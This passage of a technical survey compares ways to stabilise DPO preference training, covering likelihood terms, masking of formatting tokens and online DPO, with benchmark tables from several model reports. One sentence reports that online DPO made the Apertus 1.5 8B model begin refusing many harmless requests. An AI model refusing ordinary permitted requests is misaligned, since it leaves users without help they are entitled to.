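| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO changed every score by 0.6 points or less, so it neither hurt nor helped much. The trade-off the team had described doesn't appear here. The NLL term may have prevented it, but so may the low learning rate or the single epoch, and the report includes no run without the term.

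Most of the later improvement came in three further rounds with a different loss, which NVIDIA calls reward-aware preference optimization. The team had noticed that some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and that DPO nevertheless drove the two apart, so the model "unlearned" good answers. The new loss gives each pair a target. If g is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two answers, the loss is

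$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RA}} = \sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(\beta m)} + \left(1-\sigma(g)\right)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(\beta m)}$$

The derivative of the reward-aware loss with respect to the margin is β(σ(βm) − σ(g)), so the loss stops widening the margin when the scaled margin βm equals g, whereas DPO has no such stopping point. For example, if β = 0.1 and the reward model rates the chosen answer 0.5 higher than the rejected one, then g = 0.5. At a scaled margin of 2.0, DPO would still widen the margin, with a weight of 0.012, while the reward-aware loss would narrow it, with a weight of about 0.026.

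The first reward-aware round raised the IFEval score by 16.5 points. This gain can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the team also moved to a larger set of 300,000 pairs and started from the DPO checkpoint. The team reports that the model kept improving with each round, though its HumanEval score fell in the second and its MT-Bench score fell in the third. The team kept the NLL term throughout, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, possibly because a target for the gap between the chosen and rejected answers doesn't stop both probabilities from falling together.

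Tencent's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) cites Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 for its NLL term, and says the term stabilizes training by keeping the log-probability of the chosen answers from falling. Tencent also used a moving average of the model's weights, so we can't tell from the finished model how much the NLL term contributed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, used a coefficient of 0.2 with β = 0.1, the same values as Llama 3, and masked some tokens, as Meta's team did. They give the strongest endorsement of the NLL term from a model builder, writing that it "also proves crucial for performance". This probably shouldn't count as a second finding, because they describe no test of their own and the phrase appears word for word in the paper by Pang and colleagues that they cite for it.

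*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a more specialized use of the NLL term, in training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers. The developers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it for one epoch on 577,000 examples, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. They tried coefficients of 0.5 and 1 for the NLL term and settled on 1. Each chosen answer ended in the judgment that the dataset gave as correct, and each rejected answer argued for a wrong one. They applied the term only to the chosen answers, to avoid making poor ones more likely.

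Selene Mini's average over three kinds of judging task rose from 0.660 to 0.756, although its score on LFQA, a test of comparing long answers, fell from 0.730 to 0.688. The developers don't compare these results with plain DPO, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the likelihood term.

### A clear gain on reasoning problems

Pang and colleagues did make that comparison. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and added the dataset's human-written solution, so that every problem had at least one correct solution. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They ran similar experiments on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

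The table gives test accuracy after one round of training, with α = 1 in the combined loss:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the NLL term to plain DPO raised scores by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on MATH. Pang's team suggests that changes in the probability of the chosen solutions may explain the gains. On GSM8K, this probability fell during plain DPO, especially if the model had already undergone SFT on the same solutions, and rose with the NLL term.

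Preventing a fall in the probability of the chosen solutions can't be the whole explanation. On the other two datasets, those solutions became slightly more likely even under plain DPO, yet the model got no better at MATH.

In the table, imitating correct solutions appears to help on its own. On ARC-Challenge, SFT alone added 2.0 points, DPO alone added 5.0, and the combined loss added 7.0. The gains also roughly add up on GSM8K (9.6 for SFT, 6.2 for DPO, and 17.5 combined) and on MATH (4.3, −0.1, and 5.2). Running SFT and then DPO worked much worse on GSM8K and MATH, where the DPO stage lowered the scores reached with SFT. Training on both losses at once apparently stops DPO from undoing the gains from SFT.

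When Pang's team ran SFT on correct solutions only, incorrect solutions became almost as likely as the correct ones, probably because the two share so much text. Adding DPO to the loss corrected this, making correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still teaches this loss for reasoning, offers another explanation. It suggests that the chosen answer may be so unlike the model's own writing that DPO doesn't teach the model to produce similar reasoning. This could apply to other datasets, but it fits Pang's experiments poorly because the model wrote most of the chosen solutions.

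Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the team tried four values of α, from 0.25 to 2, and doesn't describe a separate search for plain DPO. The tests also measure only the skill the model had just been trained on, so they can't show whether the NLL term protects its other abilities. The long *GroupDPO* runs, in which the version with an NLL term avoided a collapse, have the same limitation.

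### Mixed results on chat data

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, ran a broader comparison for general chat training. They tested DPO with and without a summed NLL term in four set-ups based on Llama-3-8B. In two, they applied SFT to the base model, then trained it on existing preference pairs, about 7,000 from the HelpSteer2 dataset or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the other two, they started from Meta's finished Instruct model, which wrote several answers to each prompt from the same datasets. A reward model then picked the best and worst answers as a pair.

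They scored each model on eight fixed-answer benchmarks and on chat, shown here by length-controlled AlpacaEval:

| Set-up | Fixed-answer average before DPO | DPO | DPO + NLL | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, DPO + NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Instruct | 62.5 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 55.2 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 22.5 | 19.1 |
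| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 62.5 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 44.2 | 46.0 |

The fixed-answer scores in the last row, which looks like the strongest evidence for the NLL term, are unreliable. All eight DPO scores that make up the 62.1 average are identical to the paper's scores for a different method on HelpSteer2, so they may be a copying error. The eight scores for DPO with the NLL term average 63.9, not the printed 64.2. A similar problem may affect the results for UltraFeedback and the base model, where DPO and another method, SimPO, share seven of their eight scores.

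The two HelpSteer2 set-ups have no such duplicates in their DPO rows. With the base model, the term raised the average by 2.5 points. Nearly half of that gain came from GSM8K, where plain DPO had cut the score from 37.1 to 32.5 and the combined loss raised it to 42.1. But with the Instruct model, the term lowered the average by 2.2 points. IFEval fell from 54.1 under plain DPO to 48.2, and HellaSwag from 79.5 to 73.6.

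The chat results are more consistent. The NLL term lowered the AlpacaEval score in three of the four Llama set-ups and in all four parallel set-ups with Mistral 7B models. Most of the drops were between 1 and 3.5 points. If the term holds the model closer to the chosen answers, the model is less free to move toward whatever the judge prefers, which would explain the small drops.

Rashidinejad and Tian searched NLL coefficients from 0.0005 to 1, so the amount of imitation could differ greatly between rows. They also chose each method's settings by how well the model ranked validation pairs, which is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. The rival method they were promoting also contains an NLL term, so they had no obvious reason to make the idea look bad.

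Teams disagree about when the term matters most, but who wrote the answers doesn't seem to determine whether it helps. NVIDIA's team thought the term especially useful because the reference model hadn't written the answers in its pairs. Pang's team found it useful when the model had written them, and considers it unclear whether other pairs need it. In *Sail into the Headwind*, adding the term gave one clear gain and one near tie on pairs from existing datasets. On the model's own answers, it gave one clear loss and one gain that may not be real.

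### When imitation hurts

The quality of the chosen answers probably matters more. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so a mediocre chosen answer can still be useful if the rejected one is worse. The NLL term trains the model to copy the chosen answer. If the model already writes better answers, this makes it worse, and the pressure to copy doesn't fade as the margin between the two answers grows.

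If the chosen answers are ordinary samples of the model's own writing, the term has no effect on average. At the start of training, the average push is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. So the term moves the model only toward whatever sets the chosen answers apart from its usual ones. In Pang's experiments, that was mainly correctness. When a reward model picks the best of ten chat answers, it is whatever the reward model favors, which can include length or formatting. This could explain why the term cost the Instruct model almost 6 points on IFEval, though nobody has tested it.

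Developers who use the term tend to check that their chosen answers are good, not merely better than the rejected ones. Where no known answer existed, NVIDIA used a reward model to keep only pairs with a high-quality chosen answer, with the stated aim of keeping the model from learning from poor ones. When it relaxed this filter for the reward-aware rounds, it used the lowest NLL coefficient in its earlier range. The TeleChat team required chosen answers to score at least 8 out of 10. Selene Mini's developers removed chosen answers whose reasoning contradicted their verdict.

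A filter can't help with good answers that are missing from the chosen set. Rashidinejad and Tian analyze two ways sparse data can mislead DPO, using an example with three possible answers for each. In the first, a poor answer appears rarely but wins a comparison by chance, and DPO gives that result too much weight. An NLL term can help here because it favors answers chosen often in the data. In the second, the starting model already favors the best answer, but that answer appears rarely and loses by chance. They prove that DPO can then make the model substantially worse with a probability of at least about 10%, and that adding an NLL term doesn't prevent this.

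The same limit applies to skills that the preference data barely covers. Tülu 2 lost much of its multilingual ability during DPO on mostly English pairs. An NLL term would have kept the chosen English answers likely, but it would not have directly trained the model to stay good at other languages.

### Strong models trained without the term

Several strong recipes leave out the likelihood term. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with length-normalized DPO alone. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues searched over the learning rate, β and batch size, but not an NLL coefficient. In their comparison of 8B runs from the same checkpoint, offline DPO raised the benchmark average by 3.7 points and online DPO by 4.4. A good DPO stage evidently doesn't require the term, but without a matched run, readers can't tell whether adding it would have improved these models further.

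These teams may have needed the likelihood term less because they limited the damage in other ways. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 trained for a single epoch at a low learning rate, which gives the chosen answers less time to lose probability. The GroupDPO collapse, by contrast, appeared only late in a long run.

Some loss of probability may be harmless. *AIPO* (2024) trained a model repeatedly on new pairs with a modified DPO loss, and its performance improved even as both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely. *AIPO* still added an averaged NLL term, out of concern that such rapid changes might make training unstable.

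An NLL term might even have harmed Olmo 3. The chosen answers in its delta-learning pairs were often much longer than the rejected ones, and the term would have trained the model to copy them directly.

A builder can check in advance whether imitating the chosen answers is likely to help. The SFT checkpoint answers a sample of the training prompts, and the same reward model or answer checker scores both its answers and the chosen ones. If the chosen answers don't score clearly higher, the model has little to gain from the NLL term, and a lower learning rate or a shorter run is a safer way to limit the fall in the chosen answers' probability.

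## Why do some builders mask formatting tokens?

Meta's team masked formatting tokens in the DPO loss for Llama 3, so that these tokens no longer counted in it. Formatting tokens are special tokens that mark who is speaking and where an answer ends. The team had observed that including them in the loss could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. The likelihood term that the team added to the loss also helps keep formatting stable.

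Meta's team suspected that tokens appearing in both answers caused the faults it described, because DPO tries to make those tokens more likely and less likely at once. This explanation is plausible for the token that ends an answer, but it fails for a header that follows the same prompt in both answers. Little evidence supports masking, and some similar faults come from mistakes in preparing the data.

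### What formatting tokens do

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The chosen answer is "Paris." and the rejected one is "Lyon, I think." A chat template, the fixed format for conversations, puts a header before each message to show who is speaking and an end token after it. The two full sequences therefore have the same question, headers and end tokens, and differ only in the words between the assistant header and the last end token.

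In a live chat, the software usually supplies the assistant header, but the model has to produce the end token itself. If it doesn't, it keeps writing until it reaches a length limit, often repeating what it has already written. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, points out that such loops sustain themselves because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely.

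A loss mask assigns each token a 1 if it counts in the loss and a 0 if it doesn't. The model still reads masked tokens as context. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, DPO normally masks the prompt and the padding that fills out short sequences, and includes every token of both answers in the loss.

### Why a header cancels but an end token doesn't

If h is the change in log-probability for the assistant header and r is the change for everything after it, the margin is

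$$m = (h + r_w) - (h + r_l) = r_w - r_l$$

The header has the same h in both answers because the same tokens follow the same prompt. Its h therefore cancels in the loss, and its two gradients cancel exactly. This requires the model to treat both copies identically. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, would prevent that, but Hugging Face's software turns it off by default for DPO.

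Any other opening the two answers share cancels in the same way. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes preference pairs that branch from a common line of reasoning, and its developers masked the shared beginning to avoid harmful effects. That mask changes neither the value nor the gradient of the standard loss.

Llama 3's format is more complicated because one answer can contain several messages, such as a request to a tool followed by a reply to the user. A header in the middle of an answer follows different text in the chosen and rejected answers, so its contributions to the loss don't cancel. This may be why Meta's team masked headers as well as end tokens, though the team doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

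The final end token also follows different text. To see what that can do, suppose training could adjust only one number, a score that makes the end token more or less likely in every context. Let p_w and p_l be the model's current probabilities of stopping at the end of the chosen and rejected answers. A small increase in the score raises the end token's log-probability in proportion to 1 − p, so the two end tokens together move the score in proportion to

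$$(1-p_w)-(1-p_l) = p_l-p_w$$

If the model stops with 95% probability after the chosen answer and 60% after the rejected one, the result is −0.35, and the end token becomes less likely everywhere, including where an answer should stop. If the probabilities are reversed, the result is +0.35, and the token becomes more likely everywhere, including in the middle of an answer. The same mechanism could therefore cause both failures that Meta's team reported.

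Opposing pushes on the same token cancel if the two probabilities are equal, so they do harm only when the probabilities differ. A real model can learn to stop in some contexts and not in others, so the effect should be weaker than in this simplified case.

### How length normalization changes this

Headers stop cancelling when the loss divides by answer length. Their contribution to the scaled margin becomes

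$$\beta h\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

In the earlier example with β = 5, where the chosen answer had 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, this is −0.0375h, so training lowers the loss by making the header less likely. The coefficient's magnitude is three times the 0.0125 on each token of the chosen answer. If the chosen answer is shorter, training makes the header more likely instead.

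Masking the header probably has little practical effect. After SFT, a model gives the header a probability close to 1 following a prompt, which leaves almost no gradient, and software that treats the header as part of the prompt already masks it. Shared opening words are less predictable, so the mask in *Marco-o1 v2* would make a real difference with this loss.

End tokens are at greater risk. In the same pair, the end token gets a coefficient of 0.0125 after the chosen answer and −0.05 after the rejected one, so the net effect is to lower its probability, even if the model is equally likely to stop after both. Length-normalized DPO on pairs with longer chosen answers could therefore teach a model to stop less readily, although the other tokens also affect when it stops.

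### The evidence for masking

Meta's team presents its explanation as a hypothesis and reports no ablation. For TeleChat2.5, Wang and colleagues adopted the idea from Llama 3 but masked only the termination tokens, which fits the cancellation argument better. They call the mask necessary and state the conflict between the two answers as fact, also without an ablation. Their learning rate was a twentieth of Llama 3's, so the two reports don't show whether the mask matters more at higher learning rates.

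*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that DPO can make models worse at stopping. The researchers trained models to hold therapy conversations with autistic children without simply agreeing with a child's mistakes, using 912 preference pairs in which the two answers differed by small edits. After DPO, the models assigned a substantially lower probability to the end token at the end of the reference answers they were given than they had after SFT.

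On the test of whether a model agrees with mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B's average answer grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and its repetition rate for four-token sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13%. The researchers' alternative doubled the weight of tokens in the rejected answer that differed from the chosen one and halved the weight of the tokens they shared. This brought the end token's probability back near its SFT level and cut repetition to 0.33%.

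This result supports Meta's concern about formatting tokens more than its decision to mask them. If the end token counted as shared, halving its weight in the rejected answer would have weakened the downward push on its probability and left the upward push unchanged. But Lai and colleagues also changed the weights of many other tokens and never masked the end token alone. Removing shared tokens from the loss worked less well than giving them half weight. The training answers also averaged only about 13 to 16 characters, so the end token made up an unusually large part of each one.

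If appearing in both answers were enough to make a token harmful, common words would be a bigger problem than formatting tokens. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, tested roughly this idea by masking the most frequent token types, mostly short words, punctuation and markup. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores were:

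| Token types masked | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| None (standard DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.2% |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.1% |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7% |
| 50 chosen at random | 50.2% |

Masking 50 token types also helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by about 3 points. But masking only the 25 most frequent types lowered the score, when it should have given part of the benefit if sharing itself caused the harm. The best setting therefore looks like a product of tuning. Saini and colleagues didn't report how often their models repeated themselves or stopped early, so the experiment provides little evidence about end tokens.

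A team can also have good reason to train on formatting. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes an added DPO phase for the Ling models that used the opposite mask. The answers in each pair had identical reasoning but different formatting, and the developers masked everything except the formatting so that training would not penalize sound reasoning in the rejected answers. This phase reduced formatting errors. Likewise, if a developer builds preference pairs to teach a model when to stop, masking the end token removes part of the training signal.

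DPO doesn't always make endings worse, either. Xu and colleagues don't describe masking formatting tokens in the DPO stage of Apertus 1.5, yet degenerate outputs became rarer during preference training, falling from 1.7% to 0.6% for the 8B model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the 70B model.

### What training software does by default

Hugging Face's documentation lists no DPO setting for masking formatting tokens. Neither does Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the documentation for its Open Instruct software. Open Instruct uses the length-normalized loss by default and includes scripts for reproducing Tülu 3 8B and two OLMo 2 models. Developers who want the mask will probably have to write it themselves.

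A more immediate risk is losing the end token by accident. By default, Hugging Face's software keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, so a longer sequence loses the end of its answer. If only the chosen answer is cut off, only the rejected answer still has an end token, and training lowers that token's probability with nothing to offset it. This could happen often, because chosen answers tend to be longer. The model would then learn not to stop, much as in Meta's account, but the right fix here is to raise the length limit or drop the pair.

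A model's failure to stop can also predate DPO. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, a bug report for the same software, the contributor vwxyzjn describes SFT models that never learned to stop. The main cause was preprocessing that could leave out the end token, so the models had no example to imitate. Masking end tokens during DPO can't teach such a model to stop.

Text from tools needs a mask for a different reason: the model didn't write it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends building the mask segment by segment as the software assembles the conversation. The code should then stop with an error if the mask and the token list differ in length, or if no tokens count toward the loss.

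Such masks are unreliable when they depend on ordinary punctuation. Earlier Apertus models marked tool results with plain brackets, but the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, merges brackets with neighboring characters into hundreds of different tokens. Xu and colleagues switched to special tokens for Apertus 1.5, which let the code find the start and end of each result.

### Telling a formatting fault from too much training

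After DPO, Xu's team put Apertus 1.5 through a short further stage called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on written feedback about its answers. In early tests, the 70B model got worse, most visibly at mathematics. The team mistakenly blamed SDPO and released the 70B model without it.

After the release, the team found that the tokenizer settings had differed between the DPO and SDPO runs. With consistent settings, training was stable. The model's score for following the project's published principles rose by 2.4%, its coding score rose by 1.1% and its chat score fell by 1.2%. A lower learning rate might have hidden the fault by reducing how much the model learned from badly formatted text, but would not have corrected it.

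The team also found a fault that affected only evaluation. During pretraining, the program that converted checkpoints for testing silently dropped a setting for how the model tracks word positions. The conversion caused part of an apparent regression, so the original checkpoint was better than its scores suggested.

A few inexpensive checks help separate these causes:

| Check | Result that suggests a formatting fault | Result that suggests too much training |
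|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the starting checkpoint again with the current software | Its scores have dropped | Its scores match the earlier ones |
| Convert the same conversation to token numbers in both stages | The numbers differ | The numbers match |
| Look at the DPO loss before the first update | It isn't 0.693 | It is 0.693 |
| Test several checkpoints from the run | Damage appears almost at once | Damage grows as training continues |
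| Repeat a short run at a much lower learning rate | Broken endings remain | Broken endings become rare |

The initial loss is 0.693 as long as the model and the reference match. Ai2's software computes the reference probabilities in advance, so a later change to the template or mask would shift the initial loss away from 0.693. A fault that affects both equally would not, so a developer should also print a few full training pairs with their masks and confirm that both answers still have their end tokens.

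The end token needs its own measurement during training, because a large change in one token's probability can be hard to see in an answer's total log-probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, from researchers at Apple, reports that a small set of outlier tokens accounts for much of the change in likelihood during preference training. Builders can easily repeat the measurement that Lai's team used on held-out answers at each checkpoint. Measuring the same probability in the middle of answers would also show whether a model is learning to stop too soon.

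If the data pass these checks and the model still gets worse at stopping, masking the end token is an easy experiment, best run alongside an otherwise identical run without the mask. The end token's probability will still change under the mask, because updates for the other tokens change the same weights.

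## Does training on the model's own fresh answers reduce the damage?

Masks and extra loss terms change how a model learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. Online DPO replaces that set with pairs built from the current model's own answers.

The best-documented case, Apertus 1.5, had mixed results. Training on fresh answers improved instruction following and made degenerate outputs rarer, but the 8B model began refusing many harmless requests, and an early 70B run lost much of its coding ability. Other teams have had good results with preference pairs entirely from outside models.

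### Why it matters who wrote the answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which model would minimize the standard DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of answer y among the chosen and rejected answers, respectively. The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent.

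Training makes whatever is more common among chosen answers than rejected ones more likely, whether or not it made the chosen answers better. A small β exaggerates the difference, because the exponent is 1/β. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones would become about 1,000 times more likely, relative to one that is equally common in both. Real runs stop long before that point, but they move in that direction.

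If a large outside model wrote the chosen answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers, the ratio reflects every difference in the two models' habits of phrasing, formatting and length. When the model in training writes both, most of its habits appear equally often on each side and cancel, leaving mainly what the judge rewards.

Unfamiliar wording also takes up more of each update. As with end tokens, the push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with 60% probability gets a push of 0.4 and one with 5% gets 0.95. Text from another model contains more unlikely tokens. And if the model would never have written the rejected answer, making that answer less likely corrects none of the model's own mistakes.

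### How online DPO builds its pairs

Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 8B by repeating four steps:

1. The current model writes 12 answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, scores every answer for helpfulness.
3. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
4. The software makes one DPO update on the 256 pairs, and the updated model answers the next batch.

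The run went through 242,688 prompts in 948 steps, so the model wrote about 2.9 million answers. The 70B model wrote eight answers per prompt to save computing time. Even so, its online stage used 144 computing nodes, compared with 16 training nodes for its offline stage. Both online runs took less than 12 hours.

The judge influences every update, so its errors can accumulate. The team compared Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3-235B, the much larger model that had scored the offline data. The smaller, newer model did as well or better on three public tests of judging, with its largest lead on JudgeBench (84.0 against 77.5).

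### New pairs between rounds

For Llama 3, Meta collected new comparisons of its recent models' answers before each of six rounds of post-training, and trained mostly on the newest batches. The data therefore stayed fairly close to what the current model wrote, although the pairs didn't change within a round. Meta published no comparison with a model trained on the first round's pairs in every round.

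For Tülu 3, Ai2 collected answers from its own SFT checkpoint and from a pool of other models, and had GPT-4o rate them. Datasets that included the checkpoint's answers gave better average scores after DPO than a dataset with only the other models' answers. This was still offline training, because the checkpoint wrote its answers once, before DPO began.

A small share of the model's own answers may be enough to help. Pan and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and mixed its own answers into an outside dataset as rejected answers. Compared with using none, a 10% share raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. A 20% share did no better than 10%. When the chosen answers were of lower quality, the AlpacaEval gain shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9.

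Using the current model only for the rejected answers has a limit, however. Averaged over a model's own answers, the gradient of their log-probability is zero, as it was for the NLL term. At the start of training, the rejected side then contributes nothing on average:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

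This is SFT on the chosen answers, scaled by β/2. For small β, Pan's team extends the argument to the rest of training by adding a term that holds the model near the reference. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with fixed chosen answers and fresh rejected ones scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 74.5 on IFEval, while SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8 and 74.1. The model probably has to write the chosen answers too, as it did for Apertus, for online DPO to achieve much more than imitation.

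### Four ways to train Apertus 1.5 8B

Xu's team compared offline DPO, online DPO, offline followed by online, and a mixture that added 256 offline pairs to each online step. All four started from the same intermediate SFT checkpoint. The offline runs used the length-normalized loss with β = 25. The team evaluated the models on development benchmarks, which guided its choices, and on six held-out benchmarks, which it didn't use to select checkpoints.

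| Training | Development average | Held-out average | Benchmarks that fell (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 51.4 | 49.3 | – |
| Offline | 54.0 | 50.8 | 6 |
| Online | 54.6 | 52.0 | 9 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | 6 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 | 5 |

Models trained with online DPO had higher average scores than those trained with offline DPO, but online DPO lowered more individual scores. Most of the drops were small. The largest after online DPO were 3.5 points on HellaSwag, 3.3 on the science test GPQA, and 3.3 on AIME 2025, where a single question is worth 3.3 points.

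Online DPO's 1.2-point lead over offline DPO on the held-out benchmarks comes entirely from AGIEval, a collection of admission and licensing exams, where online DPO scored 46.8 and offline DPO 39.4. Both average 53.1 on the other five benchmarks. So this comparison gives little reason to think that fresh answers protect an 8B model's skills in general.

The two combined methods did best, though both involved more training. The mixture processed twice as many pairs per step as online DPO, and the sequence had an extra stage. The team then compared offline, online and mixed training again on four final SFT checkpoints, where online DPO matched the mixture. The team released a model trained with online DPO alone, since the combined methods' small gains on the earlier checkpoint didn't justify a second data source or another stage.

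Instruction following is where the online method stands out. The team applied each method directly to the 8B model's SFT checkpoint, with eight answers per prompt for the online run:

| Benchmark | SFT | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.2 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Multi-IF (several turns and languages) | 74.0 | 77.2 | 81.4 | 83.0 |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval even though its judge never ran IFEval's automatic checks. A likely reason is that only some of a model's eight answers will stay within a word limit. Since one model wrote them all, the best and worst may differ in little else.

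### A fault that made the answers stale

The team had chosen the online learning rate in an earlier sweep that started from a different intermediate checkpoint. A bug in that sweep made the initial model, rather than the current one, write all the answers, so the runs trained on the model's own answers but not on fresh ones. The 4.4-point average gain for online DPO, against 3.7 for offline, comes from this sweep and so doesn't measure true online training.

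Because of the fault, the sweep gives some idea of what happens when a model trains on its own stale answers. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the learning rate with the best average, the score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 79.3 to 70.5, and the score on DROP, a reading test, fell from 47.4 to 36.3. After offline DPO from the same checkpoint, the scores were 80.0 and 47.0. In the four-way comparison, after the team had fixed the fault, online DPO at the same learning rate lowered HumanEval by only 0.6 points and raised DROP by 2.9.

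If the fix caused this difference, having the model write its own pairs isn't enough, and the pairs also have to come from a recent version of the model. But the two sets of runs started from different checkpoints, so the comparison is only suggestive. Xu and colleagues kept the learning rate from the faulty sweep and report no new 8B sweep after the fix.

Among the runs in the sweep that started from an offline DPO checkpoint, the one at 5 × 10⁻⁶ had the highest average, 57.1, but scored 73.2 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. At 1 × 10⁻⁶ the average was 56.4 and HumanEval stayed at 79.1, so a builder who cared about coding would have picked the lower rate.

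### The 8B settings fail at 70B

In the online runs on the older Apertus 1.0 70B checkpoint, the 8B settings shortened the model's answers and cut its coding and mathematics scores, while a lower learning rate and a larger β avoided most of that damage. The fuller results show what else changed:

| Measure | SFT checkpoint | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1 (8B settings) | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.25 | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁶, β = 0.35 |
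|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 46.3 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 29.3 |
| Instruction following | 68.9 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| Chat | 6.4 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Tool use | 45.0 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 280 | 160 | 246 | 253 |
| Degenerate outputs | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

With the 8B settings, the model had the best chat and instruction-following scores of the three runs and produced no degenerate outputs. A model that writes only 160 tokens has little room to fall into a loop, so it can be seriously damaged and still produce few degenerate outputs. The gentler settings led to smaller gains in chat and instruction following, and all three runs lost points in tool use.

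Xu's team doesn't explain why the answers got shorter. One possibility is that many of the rejected answers were degenerate. If 8.4% of answers are degenerate and the model writes eight per prompt, about half the prompts will have at least one degenerate answer, assuming that failures are independent. Looping answers are long and a judge will score them low, so the rejected answer would often be the longest one. The judge is also told to consider whether an answer is concise. Both would train the model to write shorter answers, but nobody has tested this.

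### Offline first, then online

By the time Apertus 1.5 70B reached DPO, reinforcement learning had cut its average answer from 367 tokens to 253, and 10.6% of its outputs were degenerate. The team tried three kinds of DPO from this checkpoint, using the 8B settings for the online and mixed runs:

| Measure | Before DPO | Offline | Online | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
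| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Tool use | 43.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Mathematics | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Coding | 74.1 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Offline DPO had the highest average score because of its large gains in chat and tool use, but it lowered scores in knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Online DPO avoided those losses and removed most of the degenerate outputs. It could not restore the length of the answers, perhaps because the judge had only the model's own short answers to compare, without the longer examples that the outside models supplied.

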